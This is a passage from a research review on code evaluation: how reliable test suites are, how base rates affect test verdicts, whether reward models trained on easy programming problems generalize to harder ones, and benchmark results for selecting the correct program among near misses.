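These studies treat the contest sites' verdicts as the truth, but those verdicts also contain errors. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a problem statement and one correct solution, and had it write inputs likely to break wrong programs. They then tested 20,375 submissions that had passed AtCoder's official tests on these inputs. One agent's inputs exposed bugs in 589 submissions (2.9%), and five agents together exposed bugs in 906. A submission counted as buggy only if its output on a valid input differed from the answer that independent solutions agreed on. The agents may have missed other buggy submissions.

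### How researchers build stronger suites

A test needs an input that would break a plausible wrong program, and it needs the right output for that input. Li and colleagues made new inputs by altering existing ones, for example by changing a number slightly or swapping characters in a string. They kept an altered input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output. Small random changes will rarely produce the descending row of heights that defeats the slow program above.

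Newer methods ask a language model to write programs that generate inputs. A model can't reliably type out a network with a million points, but it can write a short program that prints one. He and colleagues combine four kinds of input:

- small inputs that the model writes directly, in the style of the problem's examples
- random inputs from a program that respects the stated ranges
- for problems with a few possible answers, such as Yes and No, random inputs for each answer
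- "hacking" inputs, for which the model describes some flawed solutions, works out where they would fail, and writes a program that generates such cases.

The last kind supplies the descending row. A separate validator program, also written by the model, discards inputs that break the problem's rules. He and colleagues then run up to eight human-written solutions and accept their outputs if two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. About a quarter of the problems also need a program to decide whether two different outputs are both right. The process costs about $0.23 per problem.

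Wang and colleagues divide the work similarly, with a feedback loop. When their validator rejects an input, it reports which rule the input broke, and the model revises its generator.

All of these methods need at least one correct program to compute the expected outputs. He and colleagues had human solutions for 68% of the problems they collected. A problem that nobody has solved has no correct program to run, so better test generation mainly improves the tests for problems that people can already solve. This limits its value for the supervision problem, which concerns tasks that people cannot yet solve.

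### Weak suites as a training reward

In *Themis*, a paper on a test-generation framework presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Ye, Liu and colleagues studied how poor tests affect reinforcement learning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 10,000 problems from KodCode, a synthetic dataset with weak tests, and the average reward quickly rose to nearly 1. Their training algorithm compares each program's reward with the average for four programs written for the same problem. When all four pass, every difference is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

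After this training, the model's average score over several coding benchmarks was 56.7%, slightly below its starting score of 57.2%. Removing problems that were too easy or had too few tests gave 57.7%. (According to the paper's text, this run still fell short of the starting model, but in the paper's table it is half a point ahead.) Generating new tests for the filtered data gave 58.8%. This last step is the cleanest comparison, and the gain from better tests was about one point.

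Themis also removes redundant tests to save computing time. Ye and colleagues have models of different sizes write wrong programs, then keep a small set of tests that still catches them. The full suites caught 95.6% of such programs, compared with 89.3% for the original TACO tests. The reduced suites, about a fifth of the size, caught 94.7%.

He et al. found a larger effect on one measure. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own. The share of benchmark problems the model solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 56.2% before training to 57.1% with TACO's tests and 64.8% with theirs. On a single attempt, it solved 38.5% before training, 37.0% with TACO's tests and 39.4% with theirs. The benchmark had only 105 problems, so each problem accounts for almost a full percentage point, and the single-attempt differences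 could easily be noise. Weak tests also don't always make training much less effective. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found a gap of only 0.2 points between small models trained with weak suites and those trained with much larger ones.

### The same suite is a worse key on harder problems

Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 5% of wrong ones, and a generator writes 1,000 programs for problems it solves 30% of the time. The suite accepts all 300 correct programs and 35 of the 700 wrong ones, so about 90% of the 335 accepted programs are correct.

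On harder problems, where the solve rate is 2%, the suite accepts all 20 correct programs out of 1,000, along with 49 (5%) of the 980 wrong ones. Only about 29% of the 69 accepted programs are therefore correct. The tests are no weaker than before, but wrong programs are so common that the ones that pass outnumber the correct ones.

In general, let p be the solve rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. A random program is both correct and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Dividing the first by the total gives

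share of accepted programs that are correct = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Passing the suite multiplies the odds that a program is correct by t/f, which is 20 here. Odds of 3 to 7 become 60 to 7, while odds of 1 to 49 become only 20 to 49. For a passing program to have a 90% chance of being correct at a solve rate of 2%, the suite would need a false positive rate of about 0.23%, roughly twenty times lower.

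*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows, using a more general version of this formula, that a user who keeps generating programs until one passes can't do better than this share, however many attempts they make.

Measurements by He and colleagues follow the expected pattern. They judged programs with CodeContests-style tests and with their own, then compared the results with official verdicts. The difficulty levels come from Luogu, a Chinese programming site. The table gives the percentage of accepted programs that were correct:

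| Programs by | Tests | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CodeContests | 92.6 | 63.9 | 39.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HardTests | 95.2 | 95.0 | 70.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | CodeContests | 99.5 | 94.8 | 86.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o | HardTests | 99.2 | 97.2 | 94.1 | 82.4 |
| People | CodeContests | 94.2 | 87.5 | 73.1 | 56.8 |
| People | HardTests | 93.3 | 85.2 | 73.7 | 64.2 |

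At the hardest levels, about 58% of the GPT-4o programs that pass the CodeContests tests are correct, compared with 11% of those from the 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems and tests. The formula predicts this difference if GPT-4o solves more of the problems. The new tests help much less with programs written by people, which were evaluated on a different set of problems. He and colleagues think this is because people submit fewer of the slow programs that the new tests' large inputs are good at catching.

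The base rate is probably not the whole explanation. Harder problems may also have poorer tests, as *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts, and the false positive rate depends on which model writes the programs. Iyengar reports that HumanEval's original tests accept 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues nevertheless found that accepted programs from weaker models are wrong more often. Both findings can hold because stronger models write far fewer wrong programs. With hypothetical solve rates of 10% for the weak model and 90% for the strong one, the formula gives 88% correct among the weak model's accepted programs and 97% among the strong model's.

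### What a noisy key does to an evaluator's score

If an evaluator that never makes a mistake is scored against the 5% suite, its measured true positive rate on the easier problems is 90%, because it accepts 300 of the 335 programs that pass the suite. On the harder problems it accepts 20 of 69, or 29%. A researcher would see poor easy-to-hard generalization, although the evaluator judged every program correctly.

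False labels are concentrated among the programs labeled "correct", of which 10% are wrong on the easier problems and 71% on the harder ones. Overall accuracy would hardly show this increase. The share of all programs with a false label rises only from 3.5% to 4.9%, because the suite correctly rejects most of the wrong programs.

Best-of-N selection has a different bias. If the test suite accepts every correct program, an evaluator gets credit for choosing any of them, but it also gets credit for choosing a wrong program that passes by luck. Its measured score is therefore too high whenever its choices include such programs. But if a batch contains one wrong program that passes and no correct ones, the researcher will count the problem as solvable and mark a good evaluator down for choosing a different program.

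The errors also affect training, because the usual loss raises the scores of wrong programs that happen to pass the tests. An easy-to-hard experiment avoids much of this problem because it trains on easy problems, which have the cleanest labels. The comparison model trains on hard problems, which have worse labels. These can make the model less accurate, but its test score may also rise if it reproduces similar errors in the test labels, so the ratio that Hase and colleagues use could be biased in either direction.

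### Can an evaluator be more accurate than its labels?

An evaluator trained on a test suite's verdicts can in principle be more accurate than the suite, if the suite's errors look random to it. Suppose 5% of wrong programs pass the suite, and the evaluator can't distinguish them from the 95% that fail. Its average penalty on these programs is lowest when it gives them all a 0.05 probability of passing. With a cutoff of 0.5, it then rejects all of them, including those the suite labeled correct.

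*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies reward noise that is drawn afresh each time, but as Zhang points out, a real suite accepts the same wrong program every time. If a suite has no descending row, every program that uses the slow method above will be labeled correct for that problem. An evaluator trained on those labels alone would learn to accept the method. It could learn to reject it only from other problems whose suites catch slow programs, so the outcome depends heavily on whether different suites miss the same errors.

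A direct test would be to train an evaluator on labels from a weak test suite and score it against a stronger one. He et al. and Wang et al. had weak and strong suites for the same problems but used them to train generators, so the evidence on evaluators is indirect. It favors models that can run code. Xie et al.'s agents corrected AtCoder's own verdicts by finding inputs on which accepted programs failed. Shi et al. had models try to break wrong submissions that weaker tests had passed. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of them, compared with 23.8% when its written reasoning was switched off.

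The evidence is less encouraging for evaluators that only read the code. Zhang asked two frontier models to judge their own wrong programs that had passed the weak tests, and they recognized the errors only weakly. Two models and one set of simple problems are not enough to settle the question, but an evaluator would have to reject these programs to improve on its labels.

A stronger suite can also be wrong. Zhang examined 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests and failed the larger suite, and confirmed real bugs in only about 48%. When an evaluator rejects a program that the tests accept, one valid input that makes the program fail shows that the evaluator was right. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) requires such a counterexample before it overturns a test verdict on repository tasks. Without one, the disagreement remains unresolved, because the program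 may be correct or the search may have missed the input that breaks it.

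## Reward models trained on easy problems and tested on harder ones

The claim that a code evaluator can learn from easy problems and then judge harder ones originated in one 2024 experiment by Sun and colleagues, a short extension of a much larger study of mathematics.

The mathematics study used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. The researchers trained generators and evaluators on levels 1 to 3, then tested them on 500 problems from all five levels. Besides ORMs, they trained process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and a hybrid of the two. The generator wrote many solutions to each problem, and weighted voting chose the final answer whose solutions had the highest total score. In one level 5 problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometer, and the question is how far it goes in 90 seconds. The wrong answer, 36 meters,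 appeared in 139 solutions, and the right one, 10 meters, in only 99. But the scores added up to 11.3 for the wrong answer and 23.7 for the right one, so weighted voting chose correctly. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a generator with 34 billion parameters reached 52.5% accuracy using weighted voting. The method consistently beat a plain majority vote, and its advantage was larger on levels 4 and 5.

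### The APPS experiment

For code, Sun and colleagues used two sizes of Code Llama, an open model from Meta. They trained each generator, and an ORM of the same size, only on introductory APPS problems. The test set had 100 introductory, 300 interview and 100 competition problems. They used the ORM for best-of-N selection because programs don't end in a short answer that can be put to a vote. In mathematics, best-of-N had worked less well than weighted voting.

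The table shows how many problems each method solved. A problem counts as solved if the chosen program passed every test. In greedy decoding, the generator writes a single program by always taking the most probable next piece of text. The rows marked "any of 16" count the problems for which at least one of 16 sampled programs passed, which is the most any selector could solve by choosing among those samples.

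| Model | Method | Introductory (of 100) | Interview (of 300) | Competition (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34B | Greedy, generator trained on all tiers | 22 | 15 | 2 |
| 34B | Greedy | 21 | 18 | 1 |
| 34B | One random sample | 21 | 10 | 0 |
| 34B | ORM, best of 4 | 24 | 26 | 1 |
| 34B | ORM, best of 16 | 30 | 32 | 3 |
| 34B | Any of 16 | 44 | 55 | 8 |
| 7B | Greedy, generator trained on all tiers | 17 | 7 | 2 |
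| 7B | Greedy | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| 7B | One random sample | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| 7B | ORM, best of 4 | 14 | 12 | 0 |
| 7B | ORM, best of 16 | 19 | 15 | 3 |
| 7B | Any of 16 | 39 | 28 | 6 |

On interview problems, the larger model with best-of-16 solved 32 of 300 (10.7%), compared with 18 (6.0%) for greedy decoding and 10 (3.3%) for one random sample. On competition problems, it solved 3 of 100, compared with 1 for greedy decoding and 0 for one random sample. Sun and colleagues conclude that an outcome reward model trained only on introductory problems significantly improves performance on both interview and competition problems.

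### How far the counts support the claim

The interview result for the larger model is solid. Best-of-16 solved 32 problems and the single random sample solved 10. Under the least favorable assumption, that they solved none of the same problems, two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 1,000 experiments. Greedy decoding solved 18, and under the same assumption a split at least as uneven as 32 to 18 would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Best-of-16 and greedy decoding probably solved some of the same problems, which makes the evidence stronger. If they shared 9, the split would be 23 to 9, which would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

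The competition result is much weaker. Three successes in 100 are compatible with a true success rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%, and zero successes with a rate of up to 3.6%, so the evaluator may have added nothing on this tier. The smaller model also went from 0 to 3 successes, but on the same 100 problems, so the two results aren't independent and may involve the same three problems. Some wrong programs also pass the APPS tests, and one false pass would account for a third of the successes. The same 3% success rate on all 1,000 competition problems in the APPS test split would have narrowed the range to about 2.0% to 4.3%.

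The baseline is uncertain too. In the paper's appendix, one random sample per problem from the larger model solves 16 interview problems and 2 competition problems, compared with 10 and 0 in the main results, presumably because the random samples differ. Measured against the appendix's baseline, the evaluator doubled the number of interview problems solved instead of tripling it, and solved one more competition problem.

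Part of the gain may only make up for what is lost by sampling programs randomly instead of greedily. On interview problems, a randomly sampled program from the larger model passes 14.5% of a problem's tests on average, compared with 19.4% for the greedy program. An ORM could recover much of that difference by rejecting programs that crash, stop halfway or print their answers in the wrong format. It could learn to do this from introductory problems without learning anything about harder algorithms.

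The mathematics experiments suggest a more optimistic explanation. An ORM learns only from final answers, yet Sun and colleagues found that its scores agreed more with a process reward model's scores than with the final-answer labels. This suggests that it had learned to recognize sound steps. Solutions to hard problems contain some familiar steps, so that ability could carry over to them. The same may be true of code, but the APPS experiment has no measurements that would distinguish this explanation from the simpler one.

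### Three missing comparisons

The main results omit the score for perfect selection, but the appendix gives it as "any of 16", the number of problems for which at least one of 16 programs was correct. Among these problems, the larger ORM chose a correct program for 30 of 44 at the introductory level, 32 of 55 at the interview level and 3 of 8 at the competition level. The smaller ORM did so for 19 of 39, 15 of 28 and 3 of 6. These fractions are approximate because the two tables seem to come from different samples.

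On some problems, so many of the sampled programs are correct that a random choice would often succeed. To account for this, one can calculate how much of the gap between the random-sample score and the best possible score the ORM closed. For the larger model, this share is (30 − 21)/(44 − 21), or 39%, on introductory problems and (32 − 10)/(55 − 10), or 49%, on interview problems. Using the appendix's single-sample counts instead gives 44% and 41%. In both cases, the ORM does not do much worse on interview problems than on the tier it trained on. This is the most encouraging evidence in the experiment, but it doesn't appear in the main results. The calculation would not mean much for competition problems, because only eight were solvable.

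Neither the experiment nor its appendix includes an ORM trained on all tiers, so the results can't show how much labels for hard problems would have improved selection. The comparison with a generator trained on all tiers measures the effect of the generator's training data, not the evaluator's. Hard training data made little difference to the larger generator, which solved 39 problems by greedy decoding after training on all tiers and 40 after training on introductory problems alone.

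On competition problems, the outcome reward model (ORM) looks worse when judged by average test pass rate than by the number of problems solved. For the larger model, the pass rate was 10.5% with best-of-4 and 10.0% with best-of-16, both below the 11.3% that greedy decoding reached after training on all tiers. This isn't strong evidence against the ORM, because it learned to predict whether a program passes every test, not how many it passes.

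The third missing comparison is selection by tests. APPS problem statements usually include one or two worked examples. A developer could run all 16 programs on those examples and discard the ones that fail, which would remove the same crashing and badly formatted programs that the ORM may have learned to avoid. The experiment shows that an evaluator trained on introductory problems selects better than chance on interview problems, but not that it selects better than filtering with these examples.

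### A geometry experiment with a hard-trained evaluator

Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, compared an easy-trained evaluator with a hard-trained one, though not for code. They call a problem easy if its reference solution has one step, medium if it has two or three, and hard if it has four or more. A 7-billion-parameter generator wrote 16 solutions to each of 184 hard problems, and every selector chose from the same solutions.

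A majority vote gave the right answer to 79 problems. Weighting the votes with an evaluator trained on easy and medium problems raised this to 85. With an evaluator also trained on hard problems, the count averaged about 98 over three training runs. A perfect selector would have reached 146.

The evaluator trained without hard problems improved on the majority vote by 3.3 percentage points, and the one trained with them improved on it by 10.5. Easy and medium labels thus gave about 31% of the benefit, though this share is uncertain because the first evaluator had only one training run. An evaluator trained on hard problems alone did about as well on the hard test problems as the one trained on all three difficulties, so the difficulty of the training problems seems to matter, not just their number.

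With a comparable generator, the same easy-and-medium evaluator improved accuracy by 3.6 points on easy and medium problems, close to its 3.3-point gain on hard ones. If Yue and Qu had measured only these two gains, transfer would have looked almost perfect. They could see the shortfall only because they also trained an evaluator on hard problems. The similar shares for introductory and interview problems on APPS could hide a shortfall in the same way.

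Their results also indicate that selection gets harder with problem difficulty, even with a good evaluator, because harder problems tend to leave fewer correct solutions in each batch. On a separate set of 441 difficult problems, they measured how often the evaluator gave its highest score to a correct solution. When only one of the 16 solutions was correct, it did so 15% of the time, compared with 6% for a random ranking. When three or more were correct, it did so 67% of the time, compared with 46%. A lower selection score on a hard tier can therefore result from having fewer correct solutions to choose from, as well as from worse judgment.

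### The evaluator as a training reward

The APPS experiment covered only selection. In mathematics, Sun and colleagues also used evaluators trained on levels 1 to 3 as rewards for reinforcement learning, but the gains on hard problems were small. Their best 7-billion-parameter generator solved 144 of the 500 test problems before reinforcement learning and 170 afterwards. The best earlier model, which had training labels for every level, solved 165. The percentages they report imply that the test set had 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones, and that 3 of the 26 additional successes were on hard problems.

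The effect of letting the evaluator score hard problems during training depended on the algorithm. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) scores new solutions as the generator changes. One generator trained with PPO on the evaluator's scores solved 39 hard problems, compared with 28 when it was rewarded for reaching the true final answer on problems of every level. Only the evaluator run also included scores for individual steps, which may explain the difference. Iterative direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse solutions. With DPO and a different training set, adding hard problems scored by the evaluator reduced the number of hard problems solved from 42 to 28.

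### Generators trained on easy data

Two other studies often come up in the same debate, but both trained models to answer questions, not to judge answers. Neither included code.

Hase and colleagues tested models on school and college science questions, general-knowledge questions and school arithmetic, using seven measures of difficulty. In their main experiments, training on easy data recovered 70% to 100% of the benefit of training on hard data. They used at most ten examples in a prompt and, in most of the other experiments, only 160 training examples. They suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has from its original training, for questions of any difficulty.

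The share fell as the gap in difficulty grew. On college science and mathematics questions, it was 74% after training on eighth-grade science questions and 57% after training on third-grade ones. But the comparison with clean hard labels may be too strict, since hard labels contain more errors in practice. When Hase and colleagues gave the easy data a 10% error rate and the hard data a 20% error rate, training on the easy data produced better results on hard questions.

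One of their methods, a linear probe, resembles an evaluator. It scores a multiple-choice question combined with each possible answer, then picks the answer with the highest score. This is much like best-of-N with four candidates, except that the question's writer supplies the wrong answers instead of a generator, and the probe has to recognize a fact or a result rather than check a long piece of work.

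Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that models usually gained most on questions close in difficulty to those they were trained on. They ranked the questions in six datasets by difficulty, using item response theory and the recorded answers of thousands of language models. They then split each ranked dataset into ten equal groups, trained a model on one group at a time, and tested it on the others. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, models trained on the easiest group improved on other easy groups but did much worse from the middle of the scale upwards. When the training and test groups were far apart in difficulty, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model before training.

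Kordi and colleagues argue that earlier work, including the studies by Hase and Sun, may have overestimated generalization from easy to hard. They disagree partly about what to measure. Suppose the original model scores 60% on hard questions, training on easy questions raises this to 62%, and training on hard questions raises it to 62.5%. By the ratio that Hase and colleagues use, easy training recovered 80% of the benefit of hard training. Kordi and colleagues would record a gain of only two points. They also started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, which leaves less for further training to add. The cases where accuracy fell below the starting point do conflict with the optimistic view, although some of the groups are small, with about 76 questions each in MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles.

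The two studies also define difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, correlated little with difficulty for language models. A split by school grade therefore puts many questions that are hard for models into the easy set, though it may still be the right split for studying the supervision problem.

These results do not contradict the APPS experiment, because Kordi and colleagues trained no evaluators, but they do weaken one argument for it. Weighted voting helps most on hard problems, and Sun and colleagues infer from this that evaluators generalize better than generators. But their generators also generalized fairly well. On the 262 hard mathematics problems, a generator trained on easy problems solved 32, one trained on hard problems solved 34, and one trained on both solved 26. The gap between training on easy and hard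 problems is so small that the experiment leaves little room for evaluators to generalize better.

### Later experiments on code

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have repeated the APPS test by training a code evaluator only on easier problems and reporting its accuracy on each harder tier, although several come close.

In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that compares two programs by running them and searching for an input on which their outputs differ. They ran 64 candidate programs on the inputs it found and chose the program whose outputs most often matched the most common output. The benchmarks ranged from the USA Computing Olympiad to the harder OJBench. The model's inputs led to better choices than the benchmark's own test inputs on the olympiad problems, but slightly worse ones on OJBench. The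 training included problems of many difficulties, and the reinforcement learning stage deliberately favored hard cases, so the results show how well such a model works on hard problems when it has hard training data. Unlike the APPS evaluator, which only read programs, this model runs them.

*CodeJudgeBench* (2025) reports accuracy separately for easy, medium and hard problems, but it tests existing models without controlling the difficulty of their training data, so a decline from easy to hard would not show whether training on easy problems was the cause. Prometheus-14B, a model trained specifically as a judge, scored below 60%, where guessing gives 50%.

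Venkatkrishna and colleagues ran the closest experiment, citing Sun and Hase as precedents for training on easy comparisons and testing on hard ones. They kept the training and test problems separate, but they varied the difficulty of the comparisons rather than the difficulty of the problems. An evaluator could do well on their hard test and still fail on problems that require an algorithm it has never had to judge.

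## Choosing the correct program among near misses

Comparison difficulty is how close the wrong candidate programs are to the correct one. It can be high on an easy problem and low on a hard one. This program should return the largest number in a list:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

Suppose a function finds the largest number in a list but starts its running maximum at 0. It works on any list that contains zero or a positive number. If every number is negative, it returns 0, which isn't in the list. Starting from `numbers[0]` would fix it. A beginner can solve this problem, but an evaluator has to consider a list of only negative numbers to tell the two versions apart.

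A much harder problem might require a program to answer thousands of queries about ranges of a list while the list keeps changing. A fast solution needs a segment tree. But if every wrong candidate computes its answers from the original list, an evaluator can reject them all without being able to check a segment tree.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, found evidence that the difficulty of judging programs is separate from the difficulty of solving the problem. They collected wrong programs that pass a weak check, such as 10% of the tests for a HumanEval problem, and mixed them with an equal number of correct ones. Two open models and GPT-3.5 judged about 60% of the programs correctly, where guessing gives 50%, and GPT-4 judged about 80% correctly. A model's accuracy in judging programs for a problem was almost unrelated to how easily it could solve that problem.

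The researchers also asked models to predict a program's output on a given input. When the program was wrong on that input, the models often predicted the correct program's output, even though they hadn't seen the task description. They seem to have read the flawed program as the correct one it resembled. These models are from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4 already made this mistake much less often than the others.

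### How Aletheia builds its lists

The most detailed experiment on comparison difficulty uses Aletheia, a test set that Venkatkrishna and colleagues built. Its problems come from CodeContests+ and have reliable tests. Language models wrote 50 programs for each problem in Python, C++ and Java, and the researchers ran each program on the problem's roughly 25 tests.

They then assembled lists of two to five programs, only one of them fully correct. All the programs in a list come from the same generator, and no two have the same test pass rate. In an easy list, the wrong programs pass at most half of the tests. In a hard list, they pass 70% to 90%, which means they fail three to seven tests out of 25. Both kinds of list exclude the closest misses, which are wrong programs that pass more than 90%. If `largest` failed only one test in 25, it would be excluded.

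The evaluator reads the problem and the whole list of programs, writes out its reasoning, and picks one. The prompt specifies that exactly one program is correct, so the evaluator can work by elimination, which makes the task easier than judging a single program. The results therefore don't measure how often the evaluator would accept a wrong program presented alone.

The training set has 50,000 easy lists on 1,247 problems, all with programs by relatively weak generators. The four test sets use other problems:

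- **Held-out easy lists** have the same generators and the same gap in pass rates as the training lists (3,000 lists, 456 problems).
- **Stronger-generator lists** keep the easy gap but take their programs from larger models (3,000 lists, 151 problems).
- **Hard lists** return to the weaker generators and contain near misses (3,000 lists, 137 problems).
- **Altered-code lists** add misleading text to the held-out lists. A wrong program might claim to be the official solution, or the correct one might carry comments that describe an error it doesn't contain (18,000 lists, 456 problems).

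### Selection and ranking

The first metric, top-1 accuracy, is the share of lists for which the evaluator selects the correct program. The test sets have equal numbers of lists with two, three, four and five programs, so random choice has an expected accuracy of 32.08%, the average of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5.

The second metric is Kendall's tau, which compares the evaluator's ranking of a whole list with the ranking by test pass rate. The evaluator judges every pair of programs separately, and each program's rank depends on how many of its pairs it wins. Let C be the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, D the number they put in opposite orders, and T the number of pairs in which both programs have equally many wins. Then

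τ = (C − D) / √((C + D + T)(C + D))

A perfect ranking gives 1, an uninformative one about 0, and a reversed one −1. (This is the version called tau-b, simplified because no two programs in a list have the same pass rate.)

Suppose four programs pass 100%, 88%, 80% and 72% of the tests. If the evaluator's only mistake is to prefer the 80% program to the 88% one, then C is 5, D is 1 and T is 0, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. Now suppose it prefers the first program to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, but correctly ranks the fourth last. The top three each have two wins, so they tie, and C is 3, D is 0 and T is 3. Tau is 3/√18, or 0.71, which is higher than in the first case even though the evaluator has failed to identify the correct program, so neither metric can replace the other.

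### Results at three sizes

Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained evaluators with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. These are the results for the full training method with the longest reasoning, with tau multiplied by 100:

| Test lists | Top-1, 1.5B | Top-1, 7B | Top-1, 14B | Tau, 1.5B | Tau, 7B | Tau, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out easy | 49.6 | 74.8 | 88.0 | 27.5 | 51.5 | 60.1 |
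| Stronger generators | 46.1 | 67.3 | 83.7 | 23.6 | 46.3 | 60.2 |
| Altered code | 41.0 | 65.0 | 83.7 | 16.5 | 46.2 | 56.8 |
| Hard | 40.7 | 53.1 | 66.8 | 8.9 | 20.3 | 31.0 |
| Random choice | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 14B evaluator lost about four points when the programs came from stronger generators or contained misleading text, but 21 points on hard lists. Its advantage over random choice on the hard lists was 62% of its advantage on held-out data, compared with about 49% for each of the two smaller evaluators.

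Training rewarded the evaluators only for naming the correct program, not for ordering the wrong ones, so a useful reference point for their tau scores is an evaluator that always ranks the correct program first and orders the rest at random. Its ranking would be perfect in a list of two, but in a list of five it would order six of the ten pairs by chance. Averaged over the four list lengths, its tau would be about 66. The 14B evaluator's 60.1 on easy lists is close to that score, but its 31.0 on hard lists is less than half of it. Ordering the wrong programs in a hard list also requires finer distinctions, since their pass rates may differ by a single test.

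*Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar et al., 2025) found a similar difference between selection and ranking. Evaluators were given five programs written by GPT-4o for each HumanEval problem, with pass rates spread from near zero to 100%. A 32-billion-parameter reward model put the correct program first 77% of the time, compared with 79% for ten tests written by a model of the same size. But it put the worst program last only 54% of the time, compared with 81% for the tests. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a program that fails its tests may still have merits that a reward model can recognize from its text.

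### Reasoning length and the training method

The full method in Aletheia is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each training list, the evaluator writes 16 responses. A response earns 1 if it names the correct program, 0 if it names a wrong one, and a penalty if it breaks the required format. Training makes the responses that beat the group's average more probable and the others less so. The evaluator then writes fresh responses for the next update, so it always learns from its own current behavior, which is called on-policy training. Venkatkrishna and colleagues compared this with cheaper methods that each leave something out:

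- To test short reasoning, they applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-Instruct, an ordinary chat model that writes a brief analysis before its verdict.
- To remove on-policy training, they used DPO on a fixed collection of right and wrong responses that other models had written in advance.
- To remove negative examples, they used a method called RAFT. The evaluator writes its own fresh responses, but learns only by imitating the correct ones.

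The other evaluators started from versions of Qwen2.5 that the company DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length. For these, the researchers also varied the limit on reasoning during training, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. The table gives top-1 accuracy on held-out easy lists and on hard lists:

| Training | 1.5B easy | 1.5B hard | 7B easy | 7B hard | 14B easy | 14B hard |
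|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning, 4,096 tokens | 38.8 | 31.2 | 57.7 | 38.6 | 63.5 | 44.2 |
| Long reasoning, 4,096 tokens | 42.7 | 36.3 | 59.5 | 46.7 | 73.2 | 54.6 |
| Long reasoning, 8,192 tokens | 46.8 | 41.6 | 65.0 | 53.2 | 78.4 | 61.7 |
| Long reasoning, 16,384 tokens (full method) | 49.6 | 40.7 | 74.8 | 53.1 | 88.0 | 66.8 |
| No on-policy training (DPO) | 21.7 | 23.4 | 63.8 | 51.2 | 82.6 | 67.6 |
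| No negative examples (RAFT) | 34.8 | 33.7 | 60.9 | 48.8 | 75.6 | 65.2 |

Reasoning made the largest difference on hard lists. The 14B evaluator gained almost 23 points from the first row to the fourth. However, about 10 of those points came between the first and second rows, where both the starting model and the style of reasoning change. DeepSeek's extra training may have improved the model's understanding of code, independently of how long it reasons when judging. The three long-reasoning rows share a starting model, so the remaining 12 points are much better evidence that longer reasoning helps.

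In Venkatkrishna and colleagues' experiments, longer reasoning made the evaluators better overall but didn't reduce how much they lost when the comparisons got closer. When the token limit rose from 4,096 to 16,384, the 14B evaluator gained 12 points on hard lists and 15 on easy ones, so the gap between them grew slightly. For the 7B evaluator, the last doubling of the limit added 10 points on easy lists and none on hard ones. These results support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that reasoning is crucial for easy-to-hard generalization.

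*CodeJudgeBench* also found that models trained to reason at length judge code much better than models that are not, though it too compares models that differ in other ways. It warns about such comparisons because swapping the order of two programs can substantially change a judge's accuracy.

On-policy training and negative examples had little effect on selection from hard lists, at least in the larger evaluators. At 14B, DPO and RAFT both scored within two points of the full method on hard lists, although DPO trailed it by 5 points and RAFT by 12 on easy ones. At 7B, DPO trailed by 2 points and RAFT by 4 on hard lists. DPO also cost about a fifth as much as the full method at 14B, so it looks like the better choice for anyone who mainly expects near misses.

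Unfinished answers explain part of the full 14B evaluator's drop in accuracy from easy to hard lists, because a response without a usable verdict counts as wrong. The evaluator gave a usable verdict on 98% of its attempts at easy lists but only 90% at hard ones, probably because it ran out of tokens while still reasoning. Among the answers it finished, 90% were right on easy lists and 74% on hard ones, so unfinished answers account for about 5 of the 21 points it lost. The DPO evaluator finished 99% of its answers on hard lists, and 68% of those were right. On-policy training may therefore have improved the evaluator's judgment of near misses while also making it more likely to run out of tokens. However, the 74% may overstate that improvement if the lists the full evaluator failed to finish were the hardest ones.

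The 1.5B evaluator trained with DPO is a more extreme case. It scored 23.4% on hard lists, which is worse than random choice, but it produced a usable verdict less than half the time because its text often never ended. About 48% of its finished answers were right, compared with 41% for the full method, though again it may have finished more often on easier lists. Its score shows that the training broke its ability to answer, but is little evidence of whether it could tell the programs apart.

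The researchers repeated the main comparisons on Olmo3, another family of open models, at 7 billion parameters. The full method reached 86.2% on held-out easy lists and 67.7% on hard ones, close to the 14B results above. On hard lists, Olmo3 with short reasoning scored 45.1% and RAFT scored 65.5%. The drop on near misses and the small effect of negative examples therefore occur in more than one model family, and the choice of starting model can matter as much as doubling the parameter count. The short-reasoning comparison is again flawed because Olmo3's short-reasoning and long-reasoning versions are different starting models.

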